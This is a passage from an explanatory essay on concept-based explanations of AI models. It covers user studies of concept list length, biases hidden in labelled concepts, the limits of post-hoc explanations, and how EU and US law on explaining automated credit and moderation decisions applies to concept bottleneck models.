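A list of correct concepts can still be too long. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) divided 125 online workers into four groups. Three groups looked at photographs of scenes and marked which concepts they saw, using lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A program then used the marks to calculate which of four scene types the model should choose. The fourth group saw example images for each type instead of concepts.

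| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's choice predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which marking the concepts correctly would have led to the model's choice, so the wrong predictions in the first three rows came from people misjudging the concepts. When asked how many concepts they preferred, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend using at most 32.

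The evidence for that exact number is weak. Predictions were about as good with 32 concepts as with 8, and the researchers acknowledge that developers looking for faults may accept longer explanations than these workers did. An auditor also starts with values the model has already calculated, but to check them she has to look for the concepts herself, as the participants did. They missed over a quarter of the concepts even with the shortest list, and the standard bird model has 112 concepts. Even with a short list, a model may use a well-named concept for the wrong reason, as Stammer and colleagues point out.

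### Where the judgment goes

Suppose the platform accepts the audit and deletes "mentions a religion" from its model. The weights now look fair, but after retraining, the encoder gives the mosque comment 0.8 for "disrespectful" and the golf club version 0.6. Their scores are 0.2 and −0.6, so the platform still removes the mosque comment and keeps the other, and the weights don't show why.

The difference may come from the people who labelled the training data. If they called mockery of religious bodies disrespectful more readily than mockery of golf clubs, an encoder with a concept accuracy of 100% will do the same. Some people would call that a bias, while others would say that the same joke does more harm to a group that already receives a lot of abuse. An auditor can see from the weight of 4 how much disrespect matters to the platform, but this dispute is about what counts as disrespect,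 which the labellers decided when they labelled the data.

Any concept that contains a judgment can hide a preference in this way. The Moral Machine model showed players' low regard for criminals because "criminal" was a separate feature. If the list had contained "deserves protection" instead, the labels would have hidden the same preference.

The value can also be ambiguous. A value of 0.60 might mean that 12 of 20 labellers found the comment disrespectful, or that all 20 found it mildly so. In the first case the platform is taking sides in a disagreement, and in the second it is punishing a minor offence.

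An auditor therefore has to treat the detector for "disrespectful" as a small opaque model with its own policy. She can run it on pairs of comments that differ only in the group they mention. She can also ask for the labelling instructions and the individual labels, and have different people relabel a sample.

### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

A developer can also leave the model opaque and explain its decisions later, without losing any accuracy. Knab and colleagues describe a common method that finds a direction in a network's internal values that corresponds to a concept, then measures how sensitive the network's decisions are to it. The network wasn't built to use the concept, so the explanation can be wrong about what drives the decision.

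An explanation of a trained model can also depend on the auditor's choice of examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier with the same method but two sets of labelled images. With the first set, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With the second, they were plaything and road. In a similar comparison, 60 of 123 units inside the network got very different names. By contrast, the weights of a CBM's label predictor don't depend on which images the auditor uses.

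Another reason to doubt these explanations is that the concepts can be harder to detect than the class they explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but each of these was harder to detect from the network's features than the bathroom itself. The classifier therefore probably doesn't find the toilet first and work out the room from there. The same objection applies to CBMs, because the bird attributes were much harder to detect than the species.

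Explanations can look convincing but have no connection to the decision. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also built a sheep model that compared each part of the face with phrases from the clinical scale and displayed how much attention it gave each phrase. The displays were tidy and the model wrote fluent reasons, but removing a phrase changed the model's score by only about 0.0001.

Explanations produced after training can still find real faults. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for shortcuts in a trained image model by splitting its internal values into concepts and simulating small corrections to its mistakes. A shortcut tends to grow stronger when the correction fixes a missed case and weaker when it fixes a false alarm. The difference is much smaller for genuine evidence. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), people used explanations of a hate speech model to rate how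 much its predictions seemed to rely on racial stereotypes. Attention displays were among the most helpful explanations, although they were misleading in the sheep example.

The evidence is mixed on whether concepts help people find faults in a model. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people chose biased concepts to remove from a model. Removing these concepts worked better than removing concepts at random and nearly as well as retraining. But participants in *When more precision is worse* (2026) did not seem to care whether a concept explanation showed an AI relying on the background of a scene. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students marked concepts they considered spurious, but all four of their tasks used models with readable parts, so there was no opaque model for comparison.

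The closest comparison may be Bogani and colleagues' email experiment, in which people noticed the model's mistakes more often when they could see its concepts. But those mistakes were errors in single cases, and an auditor is looking for a fault that affects many. Furby and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that nobody had yet shown concept models to be more interpretable than standard networks. A fair test would be to plant the same fault in a CBM and an opaque model, assign a separate group of auditors to each, and give the opaque model's group the best explanation tools available.

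### Reasons for the person affected

An auditor may study a model for weeks, but someone whose comment is removed or loan is denied usually gets only a few lines of explanation. A side channel can make that explanation misleading. Suppose the named concepts give a comment a score of −0.6 and the side channel adds 1.0, so the total is 0.4 and the comment is removed. The platform tells the writer that the comment was disrespectful, which may be true, but the comment would have stayed up if only the named concepts had counted.

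The unnamed part might raise the score because it detected a long campaign against another user, or because of the writer's dialect. It might also lower the score because it detected two friends joking. The number it adds to the score does not show whether the reason was mercy, good judgment or prejudice.

A platform could let the side channel only lower scores, so that it never counts against anyone, but the channel could still favor some groups over others. If it spares 50 of 100 disrespectful comments in one dialect and 10 of 100 equally disrespectful ones in another, writers in the second group have a fair complaint. An auditor can detect this only by knowing which group each comment belongs to. The platform could also recalculate each decision without the side channel and, where the result changes, have a moderator decide and record a reason.

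Laws differ on what counts as an acceptable reason for a decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender may, for example, compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, then report the largest shortfalls.

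A CBM with a linear label predictor suits this rule well. If "stable income" has a weight of 3, and the applicant's value is 0.2 while applicants who were barely approved average 0.7, income lowered the applicant's score by 1.5 points relative to theirs. The reason must be specific, so a concept such as "financially irresponsible" would probably fail. A list of named concepts would also be inaccurate if a side channel had determined the outcome.

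A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU data protection law entitles people in her position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. A complicated formula isn't enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

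A CBM can easily show how a different concept value would have changed the result. But the customer can't tell from a score of 0.7 for "unstable finances" which of her data produced it. A concept list would probably satisfy the ruling only if each concept described the data closely, as "missed two payments last year" does, or if the company also explained how the encoder used the data.

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for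 judging individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) names other high-risk areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Ordinary comment moderation is not among them, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users which rule a removed post broke and what facts they relied on.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the timetable as amended in July 2026, the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so until then a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

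Under Article 86, a concept list could supply the main elements of a decision but not the system's role in it. A rejected job applicant would also need to know whether a recruiter had weighed the model's score against other evidence or simply accepted it. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant can dispute "no driving licence" by producing the licence, but to dispute "poor cultural fit" she would need to know who labelled the examples and what they took the phrase to mean.
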